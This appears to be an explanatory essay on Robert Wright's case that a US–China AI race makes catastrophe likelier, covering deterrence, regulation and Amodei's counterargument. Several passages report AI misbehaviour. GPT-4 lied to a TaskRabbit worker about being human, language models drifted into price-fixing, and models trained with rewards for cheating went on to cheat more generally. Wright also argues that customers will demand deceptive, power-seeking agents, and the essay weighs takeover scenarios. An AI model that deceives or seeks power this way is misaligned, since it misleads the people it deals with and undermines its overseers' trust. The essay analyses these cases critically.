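# Robert Wright's case against a US–China AI race

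## Robert Wright's work and what he took from interviewing AI researchers

Robert Wright (born 1957) is an American journalist and author who argues that the United States and China make an AI catastrophe more likely by racing each other. Much of Washington, and some heads of AI companies, accept the "race framing", the view that the two countries are competing for decisive AI supremacy and the US must get there first. Wright thinks the worst dangers of AI cross borders, so neither country can protect itself without the other's help. He took up AI risk in earnest only in 2023, after four decades of writing about evolution, religion, technology and foreign policy.

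Wright is best known for his books. *The Moral Animal* (1994) introduced general readers to evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped the human mind. *Nonzero* (1999) extended the evolutionary story to human history. *The Evolution of God* (2009) was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize, and in *Why Buddhism Is True* (2017) he recommended meditation as a remedy for biases that evolution left in us. In 2005 he co-founded Bloggingheads.tv, a site where pairs of people debated by webcam. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* that the young Ezra Klein and Ta-Nehisi Coates were regulars. Wright now publishes the NonZero Newsletter and hosts a podcast of the same name. He made his political case about AI in a 2023 Washington Post essay, and has since interviewed people on several sides of the China question, including the safety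 researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology analysts Paul Triolo and Lennart Heim. Simon & Schuster published his sixth book, *The God Test*, in June 2026.

### Non-zero-sum games and the direction of history

A non-zero-sum game is an interaction in which both sides can gain or both can lose. For example, when two drivers face each other on a single-lane bridge, both get home if either backs up, and both stay stuck if neither does. Chess is zero-sum because one player can win only if the other loses.

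In *Nonzero* Wright argued that evolution keeps producing non-zero-sum games, in which players can gain or lose together like partners in bridge, and keeps rewarding those who play them well. He retraced the sequence with the podcaster Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* (2026). Strands of self-copying molecules came to build cells, cells joined into many-celled organisms, and some organisms formed societies. Many-celled life arose several times independently, which Wright takes as a sign of a strong push in that direction. Once humans appeared, cultural evolution took over, meaning change over generations in everything people pass on by means other than genes. Hunter-gatherer bands grew into chiefdoms and eventually into a world economy, because writing, money and telecommunications kept increasing the number of people who could profit from dealing with one another.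 Wright also gives a large role to arms races, and to wars that forced people to organise in bigger groups. He sees the process leading to something like the "noosphere" of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who in the 1920s imagined communications technology joining human minds into a planetary brain.

Critics have disputed Wright's claim that evolution has a direction from the start. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker objected in Slate in 2000 that human-like intelligence was no more "in the cards" than an elephant's trunk. Wright answered that intelligence, unlike trunks, set off a second, faster kind of evolution. Reviewing *The God Test*, the critic for The New Republic calls the idea "mostly hokum" because bacteria, crabs and worms are still here, while many complicated creatures have died out. A reviewer on the blog Finite Ape, who has read Wright for some fifteen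 years, adds in a 2026 review also titled *The God Test* that selection can favour simplicity too, as when cats' brains shrank under domestication.

These objections damage the cosmic version of the thesis, but the argument about China requires only that the US and China be in a game that both can lose. The history of the crab has no bearing on whether they are, which depends on pandemics and computer networks in this century.

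The drivers on the bridge need to know more than that their game is non-zero-sum. Each also has to guess what the other thinks is going on. Wright calls this skill cognitive empathy, which means understanding how another party sees a situation without having to share its feelings or agree with it. A shopkeeper who realises that an angry customer believes the till overcharged him can sort the matter out without getting angry or conceding the overcharge. Wright wants governments to do the same with adversaries, but he believes people are bad at it because we evolved a bias toward thinking our own side is right.

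Wright was under contract for a book on cognitive empathy when he began trying out GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in 2023. He gave it a layered story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end. The model replied with one word, "schadenfreude". Wright told Lichtenberg that this was when he understood how far the technology had come, and that it reminded him of a man he had interviewed forty years earlier.

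### What Wright got wrong in 1983

While Wright was researching an article on AI for The Wilson Quarterly, a colleague of Geoffrey Hinton's told him to go to Hinton for the "gospel" on neural networks. Hinton was obscure then and is now a Nobel laureate. Most researchers at the time wanted machines to reason by applying formal rules to symbols. Hinton wanted to connect large numbers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and rely on the pattern of connections instead. Wright recalls in *The God Test* (2026) that his article described the two camps fairly enough but missed what was radical about Hinton's.

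Wright illustrated neural networks with a model by the researcher Jerome Feldman that interpreted the sentence "John threw a ball for charity." One unit stood for "throw" in the sense of hurl and another for "throw" in the sense of host. The "host" unit was closely linked to the "dance" sense of "ball", which was closely linked to "charity", so those three reinforced one another and outweighed the other reading. Somebody who already knew what the words meant had to put the links in. Wright assumed there was no other way, as did the founders of the field, who proposed in 1955 to describe intelligence precisely and then build a machine to match the description.

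Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work the other way round. A new model starts with no information about what any word means. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and after each prediction the strengths of its internal connections are adjusted to reduce the error slightly. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model represents each word by a long list of numbers, called a vector, which works like map coordinates. Wright gives the example of a map with two dimensions, lethality and speed, where a rattlesnake is at (8,3) and a tiger at (10,10). Real models use thousands of dimensions and place "shoe" nearer to "boot" than to "tree", although nobody entered definitions of these words. Hinton had shown the same effect on a tiny scale in 1986, when he trained a network of about ninety units on family trees. The network separated "niece"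 and "sister" from "nephew" and "brother" without being explicitly given the concept of gender.

Wright concludes from this that people set out to build machines that think and ended up with "machines that invent machines that think." The same procedure works on pictures and sound, so he sees no clear limit to the mental functions it could reproduce. He prefers to call training a kind of evolution that does in months what natural selection took ages to do.

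The Finite Ape reviewer thinks this makes the machines sound spookier than they are, and is right about the history. Linguists were proposing in the 1950s to define a word's meaning by the words that appear around it, and later researchers designed their models so that the vectors would capture meaning. The reviewer is also right about the mechanism, since natural selection picks among variants that already exist, while training calculates how to adjust each number, without a population or random mutation. But the reviewer grants that nobody chose the coordinates by hand, which is all Wright's forecast of continued progress requires. If engineers can get a new skill out of a model by supplying data and computing power, they don't have to wait for a theory of how the skill works.

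### Guests who alarmed him and guests who didn't

In 2010 Wright interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist who has become the best-known person predicting that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) will cause human extinction. Yudkowsky was then still changing from an AI enthusiast into a "doomer". Wright was dismissive, and later told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been "kind of a jerk" about it. He has since gone through the AI takeover scenarios and says, with some regret, that he can't dismiss them entirely.

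Wright stops well short of adopting Yudkowsky's view. He concedes in the book that Yudkowsky cannot describe how a takeover would go, and repeats Yudkowsky's explanation that such systems are unpredictable by nature. The Finite Ape reviewer calls this theology. The complaint has some merit, because nobody can check a scenario that can't be specified. Wright's observation that a system with one goal will adopt others that serve it is better supported. In an early test, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and lied to the worker about being human. The reviewer points out that the researchers had designed the set-up and told the model to reason aloud, and that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what drove its behaviour. The episode is therefore good evidence that a model can deceive when deceiving helps with the job, but weak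 evidence that it has any standing inclination to do so.

Wright has also sought out people who think the whole discussion of AI is inflated. In January 2026 he recorded *The Case Against AI* with the computational linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, says the two have been proud to be called "AI hype busters". Bender coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models in 2021, on the ground that they repeat what they have learnt without understanding it (The India Forum, 2025). *The AI Con* describes ChatGPT as souped-up autocomplete and rejects the claims of both doomers and boosters. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who listened to the episode, remembers Wright spending ninety minutes naming things AI could do while his guests answered that they were useless. Wright also asked how they could be sure that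 AIs are not conscious, given that nobody can be certain even of other people. According to *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of the book, Bender replied that she does not converse with people who won't start by accepting her humanity.

That reply defends something valuable, but it doesn't answer the question about machines. Wright separates understanding from consciousness. He doesn't rule out that AIs are conscious and says nobody can find out. Readers can reserve the word "understanding" for conscious beings without affecting his argument, because the dangers he describes depend on what the systems can do. An AI that finds security holes in a bank's software is a problem for the bank whether or not the AI is conscious.

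The rest of the podcast's archive leans toward guests who are worried about AI. In *AI and Existential Risk* (2023), Wright talked to Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture about topics including open-source models and the effort to see inside AI systems. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark discussed the 2023 open letter he had helped organise, which called for a pause in AI development. Later that year Wright (2025) spoke with David Krueger, of the University of Montréal, about "gradual disempowerment", the prospect of people losing control to AI bit by bit, without a coup. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the guest whose influence on Wright is easiest to trace. He uses the word "singleton" for any mechanism that coordinates the whole world, from a loose democracy to a tyranny run by machines. Wright says he and Bostrom largely agree that technologies like AI make some form of global governance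 sensible, and that it could also come about in very ugly ways. Wright has come to think that global governance is likely to emerge one way or another, and that people can still influence how.

### How he ranks the dangers

Wright came away from this work with a ranking of AI's risks from most to least likely, which he set out in Rozenshtein and Wright's *Scaling Laws* conversation (2026). He regards some social disruption as certain. He expects jobs to disappear or change, and friendship, romance, family life and national security to change too, much of it at once. Even if people eventually adapt well, he expects a big shock. He thinks it less likely, but clearly possible, that somebody could use AI to build a pathogen far worse than the one that caused COVID, or that a hacking program could copy itself from data centre to data centre, taking over computing power as it spreads. He used to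 dismiss the idea of AI taking control of the planet, but now finds it "hard to rule out completely".

Rozenshtein pointed out that the book gives most of its attention to rogue AI, the most speculative item on the list. Wright agreed, and explained that readers need more persuading about it. In the near term, he worries more about the less speculative items. This matters for judging him because his main practical conclusion, that AI development should go more slowly, already follows from the first item on the list, since a society with a lot of adjusting to do could use the time. When companies complain that a regulation would slow them down, he would like the answer to be that this is a benefit of the regulation.

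### The market for deceptive agents

AI safety researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend and to be honest about it. Wright doubts that the honest model would win even if they succeed, because customers choose among models and don't want perfect honesty in something that works for them.

If Wright sends an AI agent to negotiate for him and he has no other offers, he does not want the agent to volunteer that fact or admit it when asked. On social media, he would want it to present a selective picture of him. If a company tells an agent to use its accounts to maximise revenue, the best agent will be the one that notices who has influence and flatters them. So people would want agents that deceive and pursue power even if no AI had ever tended to do either. The problem is worse on long assignments, where an agent may carry out a strategy over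 months, in steps that no manager follows, and be rewarded at the end for the result. Wright compares this to a firm that asks its employees no questions as long as nobody gets arrested.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. In a study Wright describes, two language models setting prices for competing widget makers were allowed to talk to each other and drifted into price-fixing. Labenz mentioned similar behaviour in Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The Finite Ape reviewer accepts the logic of selection by customers and notes that every product evolves in this sense, but thinks the process is at an early stage because developers get slow, limited feedback from users.

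Wright's argument also has a gap. His examples establish demand for agents that mislead third parties, but the frightening case is an agent that misleads its owner. A lawyer who keeps a client's secrets from the other side isn't thereby a danger to the client. The first kind of deception leads to the second only if the habit spreads, which it sometimes does. Labenz told Wright that when training rewards a model for cheating on one kind of task, the model tends to cheat more generally. Developers can reduce this effect by telling the model beforehand that cheating is allowed in that exercise. But an Anthropic employee conceded to Labenz that training models for long periods in competitive environments, where deception is often rewarded, would probably cause trouble, and companies have commercial reasons to train them that way. Wright's version of the alignment problem is therefore partly a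 problem about competition, and rivalry between nations gives companies a further excuse for skipping precautions.

### The charge of hype

Most of the scepticism Wright meets comes from the political left, where he has many friends. They tell him that talk of world-changing AI is marketing, and that even the warnings are meant to sell stock. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes the same habit in a movement that has convinced itself to hate, mock and ignore the technology.

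The left-wing reviews of *The God Test* are better than that. The New Republic's critic sees belief in a coming machine god as a new form of religion and compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because the stakes are infinite. Diderot replied that an imam could say the same, and the critic suggests that people betting on a machine god have the same trouble knowing which god to bet on. The critic considers AI a tool and thinks doomers and evangelists alike have forgotten their humility. Jacobin's review, *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind*, commends Wright's faith in humanity and describes the book as a manifesto for moving slowly, but asks for "skepticism and resistance, not AI accommodation" and democratic control.

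Wright invites some of this criticism with his title. He is agnostic, and says he means the kind of test a god might set, in which people must shape up or face the consequences. The comparison with Pascal applies to only part of his position. It works against anyone who would reorganise the world over a minute chance of infinite loss, which is a fair worry about the takeover scenario, but not against someone who starts from disruption he thinks is nearly certain.

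Wright responded to the charge of hype in June 2026 by saying that the word was getting harder to use, and pointed to mathematics and computer security. Both have advanced a lot since then. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a full year was four. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no financial interest in hype, reported the same month that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Even so, "souped-up autocomplete" no longer seriously describes what these systems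 can do.

The evidence on biological weapons is more comforting, though less so now that the models tested are well over a year old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues found that AI help made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Nobody has shown that the kind of self-spreading hacking program Wright fears is loose in the world, let alone that a takeover has happened.

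Despite all this, a company's motives may still be suspect, since it may profit from a warning that happens to be true. But that suspicion is a poor fit for some of the people giving the warnings, such as Hinton, who left Google and then told the public he was afraid.

The New Republic's critic has one objection that doesn't depend on hype. Wright hopes that AI, as a common threat, will push humanity to cooperate. The critic, who shares his liking for international institutions, answers that nuclear war has been a common threat for eighty years and has made us "neither wiser nor more cooperative". This is an overstatement, because Washington and Moscow did sign arms-control treaties. But they signed them as enemies, after a crisis that nearly killed a great many people, and Wright hopes for something better.

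## Why Wright thinks a race makes catastrophe more likely

Wright hopes for an end to the hostility itself. He made the case in a June 2023 essay that ran in The Washington Post and, as *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), in his own newsletter. He called for a change in foreign policy as large as the one that followed the American diplomat George Kennan's 1947 "X" article, but toward engagement. Kennan had argued for "containing" the Soviet Union. Wright wrote that the US should reverse its slide into a second cold war and draw China into an international effort to guide AI.

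Washington was already discussing regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just told the Senate that the technology could "go quite wrong" and suggested requiring a federal licence to build the most powerful systems. Wright thought this wasn't enough, even against troubles he considered nearly certain. In the Post's version, *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI, First Prevent Cold War II* (2023), he listed big waves of unemployment, new weapons for online partisans, and better tools for hackers and for "mind hackers", his name for people who draw the vulnerable into dark worlds. He asked whether American foreign policy should be organised around AI instead of "Cold War II".

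Wright cited Hinton in support, who had said his "one hope" was that the two countries would see they were in the same boat, and had pointed to the arms-control agreements between Washington and Moscow. That precedent is awkward for Wright because those two governments were enemies. Wright answers that AI requires more intrusive monitoring, under rules that have to change as the technology does, and that hostile governments are much less likely to accept it. The difference is real, since satellite images can be used to count missile silos but don't show what a data centre is training.

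### "But China"

Wright wants the US to slow down at home too. The "But China" argument against this is that the US cannot regulate or slow AI because China would then pull ahead. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the China podcast Sinica, introduces it in *But China!* as the talking point Wright considers most likely to lead Americans astray. Wright told Rozenshtein that some people in Silicon Valley find the argument convenient for fighting regulation, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sincerely believes that democracies must reach superintelligence first.

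There is good evidence that technology companies have invoked competition with China when it suited their interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work). He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests on powerful models before release, on the ground that it would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked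 for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and used it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Transformer discloses that its main funder has also supported think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's policy of containing China, so the article partly criticizes work its own funder supported. Showing that companies make the argument is easier than showing that it succeeds. California has since adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to report, among other things, how they protect their models from theft.

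The argument also depends on safety rules being expensive, but the proposed rules are cheap. Scott Alexander, a blogger who accepts the race framing and wants America to win, estimated their effect in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which he reckoned was worth one to two years. The leading bills would have companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. Alexander supposed that the tests would cost a company $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6, which was then still to come. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the total closer to 1%. Even with another 1% for the next round of demands, the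 US would still have an advantage of about 9.8 to one.

This only partly helps Wright, because he wants society to have time to adjust, and a rule that adds 2% to costs doesn't provide much. If the US stopped for a whole year on its own, it would use up between half and all of the lead that Alexander describes, making "But China" a serious objection. Americans who care about the lead can therefore support the cheap rules, but not a long slowdown, without waiting for China.

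People in China hear the same argument about the United States. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan, whose first line describes a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

### The temptation to strike first

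Wright says the situation is volatile as long as both governments believe that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate the other. He doesn't know whether superintelligence would really give a country that power. As the two countries get near it, AI speeds up AI research, so a lead of two or three months could become too large to close. The country slightly behind then has a strong reason to do something drastic while it still can, possibly a military strike, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

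Wright took the point from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. In January 2025, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War," but the advice in the paper, which came out in March, was rather different.

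Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence. It would sabotage the project covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb it. Advanced AI is easy to disrupt at present because it depends on chips from a fragile supply chain, companies with lax security, and data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. A state that tries to gain dominance can therefore expect to lose its project, and may decide not to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

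*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), doesn't rely on the threat of sabotage alone to keep the peace. It recommends that rivals agree on a ladder of responses, so that a small provocation doesn't bring a large attack. It also recommends that governments build data centres far from cities and let one another see enough of their AI projects to avoid panic. This is closer to Wright's position than the military language suggests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of the race, doesn't count MAIM as racing, since mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

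Wright released a podcast interview with Hendrycks on the day the paper came out. In an accompanying note, *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, he explained why he doubted the arrangement would be stable. Nuclear deterrence forbids a nuclear attack, which everybody can recognise, but the rules under MAIM are fuzzier and each side can interpret the other's actions differently. A new data centre might be a commercial investment or the start of a bid for dominance. Each government would need to know when the other felt threatened, and Wright thinks the US has historically been very bad at this sort of cognitive empathy. He suspects, for example, that China finds American chip controls more threatening than officials in Washington realise.

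Hendrycks has since answered similar criticisms from other people in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), written with his colleague Adam Khoja. They say that complaints about MAIM are often complaints about the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even without MAIM, and an agreed escalation ladder with inspections would reduce the temptation. They also think critics rely too much on the nuclear comparison, because MAIM works by disabling a threatening project before it succeeds rather than by retaliation. Finally, they reject the claim that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

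Wright agrees that the race is the source of the instability, but the point about preemption gives him more reason to worry. A state that preempts, unlike one that retaliates after an explosion, acts on an estimate of what its rival is about to do, and that estimate may be wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, the rival will learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line, but it would have to interpret them correctly while its computers were under attack. Their example of preemption, the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, isn't reassuring either. The US has since gone to war with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, whereas China has hundreds.

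It is also unclear how much warning anyone would get. The main red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems that do AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, too soon for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. *Against racing to AGI* raises another concern, that if companies made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja do want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but a lab left vulnerable to Chinese sabotage would also be vulnerable to theft.

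The scenario, including Wright's version, depends on what Beijing believes about superintelligence. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, because they are so relaxed about trailing by a year or two. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. If Transformer and Alexander are right, China has little reason to bomb anything at present, though Americans who keep announcing that the winner will take everything are making it more likely to change its mind.

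Labenz saw one way this might go at a war game in Berkeley in November 2024, which imagined very fast AI progress in 2027. He reported in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* that the simulation included a war between the US and China even though the AIs were relatively benign. One afternoon of role-play is poor evidence about how governments would act.

### Dangers that cross borders

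Wright's biggest reason for rethinking relations with China is that American rules for American companies won't keep out dangers created with AI abroad. This would be true even if no one sought dominance. Someone in another country could use AI to make a new pathogen or a self-spreading hacking program, and a group without government backing could release either one. Each country therefore needs to know that others are not developing certain kinds of AI, which Wright expects to be harder to verify than nuclear arms were. A race makes matters worse, he told Labenz, because it greatly reduces what rivals know about each other and pushes developers to release models without adequate safety tests.

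Wright drew a conclusion about foreign policy from this in NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning*, in August 2023. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman had just written in Foreign Affairs that AI governance must be "watertight everywhere", since a single loophole could be dangerous. They hoped that the US and China could cooperate on AI while remaining adversaries on other things. Wright thought their proposal wasn't radical enough. If the stakes are that high, he argued, cooperation matters far more than any of the two countries' disputes, and both should reorder their foreign policies accordingly.

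But if the "watertight" premise is right and one leak is fatal, even a détente between two countries won't save anybody, because any of nearly two hundred others could be the source of a leak. If the world can survive some leaks, then partial measures are worth having, and a government can take many of them alone. It can fix its own software and stockpile protective equipment whatever China does. Wright's milder claim to Rozenshtein, that national policy *alone* can't keep a nation safe, is easier to defend. He also accepted in that conversation that two countries on tense terms can still make some deals, though he doubts that a few separate agreements will be enough as time goes on.

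Rozenshtein replied that even the most extreme China hawks would welcome cooperation if they could get it, just as the nuclear strategists of the early Cold War would have been happy to be friends with Moscow but didn't think they could.

### A game of racing and restraint

A small game can illustrate the problem. Wright doesn't put numbers on it, so the ones here are arbitrary. The US and China each choose whether to race or restrain themselves, without knowing what the other will do. The middle column gives their payoffs when racing carries no special danger. In the right-hand column, racing by either country creates a risk of catastrophe that lowers both countries' payoffs by 2 on average.

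| Outcome | US, China: no shared danger | US, China: shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the US races | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Only China races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without the danger, the US does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and if it described AI accurately, the "But China" argument would be hard to answer.

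With the danger included, the US no longer has a reason to race if China holds back, because it gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the US still does better by racing, which gets it −1 instead of −2. Its best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks China is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) to the US on average, and racing is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*). Restraint is better only if *p* is more than 50%.

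So two governments that understand the danger and would both prefer to hold back can still end up racing because neither trusts the other. The bigger the danger, the less trust they need. With these payoffs, the threshold for *p* is 1 divided by the harm from the catastrophe, so if the harm were 4, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* was above 25%. A hawk and a dove could agree completely about AI and still disagree about policy, because the dove thinks China would probably hold back and the hawk doesn't.

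The game leaves out a lot. It has each government choose once, without knowing the other's choice, but real governments can slow down a little, see whether the other side follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. This makes restraint less risky, at least until one side has a lead that the other can't close. The game also has no option for sabotage. It treats each country as one player, although a company may profit from a race that is bad for its fellow citizens. It sets the danger at the same level whether one country races or both do, whereas Wright thinks competition itself makes developers careless. It also assumes that the winner keeps its prize unchallenged.

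### Disorder at home

Wright doubts that a race would save the world from authoritarian rule, as its supporters hope. He complained to Labenz in 2024 that people pay too little attention to "sheer destabilization", and said that a country that declares an existential arms race is choosing to have the disruption sooner. In June 2026, The Cognitive Revolution summarised his view that destabilising a nation can itself lead to authoritarianism.

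In *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, Wright told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a dystopia within about eight years was "disturbingly likely". He guessed that the chance of human extinction within a century was around 4 or 5%, but that the chance of things getting "really bad" in the next few decades was over 50%, because people aren't taking AI seriously enough to prevent it.

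Social breakdown sometimes ends in dictatorship. Mass unemployment helped destroy German democracy in the 1930s, while the US kept its elections. AI might make the American outcome less likely next time, because a government with capable machines needs fewer willing people to watch and police everyone else. Wright told Rozenshtein that letting the executive branch get too much control over AI is perilous, and that one virtue of having Trump as president is that it makes people notice the danger. He admits that this is a problem for his own side too, because he wants governments to regulate AI, and regulation gives them power over it.

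It is also hard to say how much of the hurry comes from China. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry, and Wright lists rivalry between labs, and between the corporations that use their products, alongside rivalry between nations. Better relations with Beijing wouldn't directly slow these companies down, but would take away "But China", their best argument against rules that would slow them all. Wright's fear of disorder at home therefore depends heavily on his being right about that argument.

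Wright also suggests, as an aside, that because China is authoritarian, it may have more of an interest than the US in regulating AI and not going too fast. China could then become the more stable society and beat the US that way.

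## The case for keeping an American lead, and Wright's answers

Dario Amodei wants to avoid a future in which a stable, authoritarian China has the world's best AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good AI could do, but in it he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. AI makes propaganda and surveillance easier, and autocrats depend on both. He concluded that democracies must have the upper hand when the most powerful systems arrive. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Its adversaries would become increasingly isolated until they were better off giving up the competition. Amodei hopes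 this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

He gave the fuller argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). It imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He argues that a dictator with a swarm of autonomous drones wouldn't have to worry about soldiers refusing orders, and could use AI to read everyone's messages and list those who disagree with the government. In his view, a country without comparable AI would be as defenseless against one that had it as mice in a war against humans.

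Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind. A rival might use powerful AI to find the country's submarines, or win through propaganda and surveillance without doing anything that obviously called for a nuclear response. Other defences, such as drones to fight off drones, would need AI as good as the attacker's, and by then the country might be unable to catch up.

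Wright told Rozenshtein that he would like a balance in which neither country dominates AI. Amodei thinks that even a stable balance could be terrible, because each autocracy could use its own AI to repress its people permanently, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Even if a balance protected Americans from Beijing, it wouldn't protect the Chinese, whom Amodei considers the most likely victims. Wright has little to offer them, because he wants the US to stop trying to change how other countries govern themselves.

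Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because it combines strong AI capabilities with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state that it has already used against the Uyghurs. His argument doesn't require China to be unusually wicked, and he also lists democracies and AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. He wants democracies to rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

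### Spending the lead on safety

A lead might also make AI safer. Amodei admits that building AI carefully takes time, which conflicts with staying ahead of autocracies. In January 2026 he called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", because nobody could make the autocracies join in. But he thought a slight slowdown was possible. If the US kept chips from China for a few years, democracies would have a big enough lead to build AI more carefully and still finish first.

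Labenz described a version of this to Wright on The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026, as the plan he believed people at Anthropic had in mind. The reasoning is that AI systems will at some point become smarter than the people in charge of them, and that making this transition safe will be very hard. Researchers probably can't manage it until they have powerful AI to help. So the leading company should build as large a lead as it can, then use it up at the critical moment to work slowly with its best AI on getting the next steps right. Labenz thought they expected to have perhaps three to six months for this, in 2028 or 2029, and said he didn't like the odds.

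Wright replied that a rival has the most reason to attack as superintelligence approaches, and that the plan assumes alignment will work out. He anticipated the objection that his own plan, a rapprochement with China, also needs a great deal to go right. He agreed, but said that if every route depends on so much going right, people should want more time to think and to arrange international cooperation.

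This is a good argument for wanting time, but the buffer from an American lead also provides time, which the US can use without asking Beijing. An agreement could provide years instead of months, but only if Beijing signs it and keeps to it.

Using a lead to slow down for safety also shrinks it. If the US is a year ahead and wants to finish six months ahead, to be comfortably first, it has only six months for safety. No single company can use the whole country's lead, either. If Anthropic stopped for six months by itself, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it. To deal with this, Amodei wants a common legal framework for companies in the democracies. His plan therefore needs the kind of regulation that the "But China" argument helps to block.

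Shortly before Wright's book came out, Anthropic published a paper suggesting that a slowdown or pause might become necessary and proposing to study what it would take. Wright gave the company some credit, but asked how this could be the first time the idea had occurred to it. By September, leaders of several AI companies had publicly supported slowing down, and a group of chatbot subscribers had sued the companies over it. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers considered this support an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

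### Would China impose its system on other countries?

Many people in Washington want the US to keep its lead because they fear that a dominant China would make everyone else live under its system. Wright calls this a "consistently unexamined assumption". He suspects that Americans are partly projecting, since the US has invaded and sanctioned countries to change their governments. He asked Rozenshtein to imagine a Martian deciding which country shouldn't have utter dominance in AI. The Martian might notice that China hasn't invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the US has done so illegally at least once per president on average. Wright wasn't suggesting that China should dominate instead.

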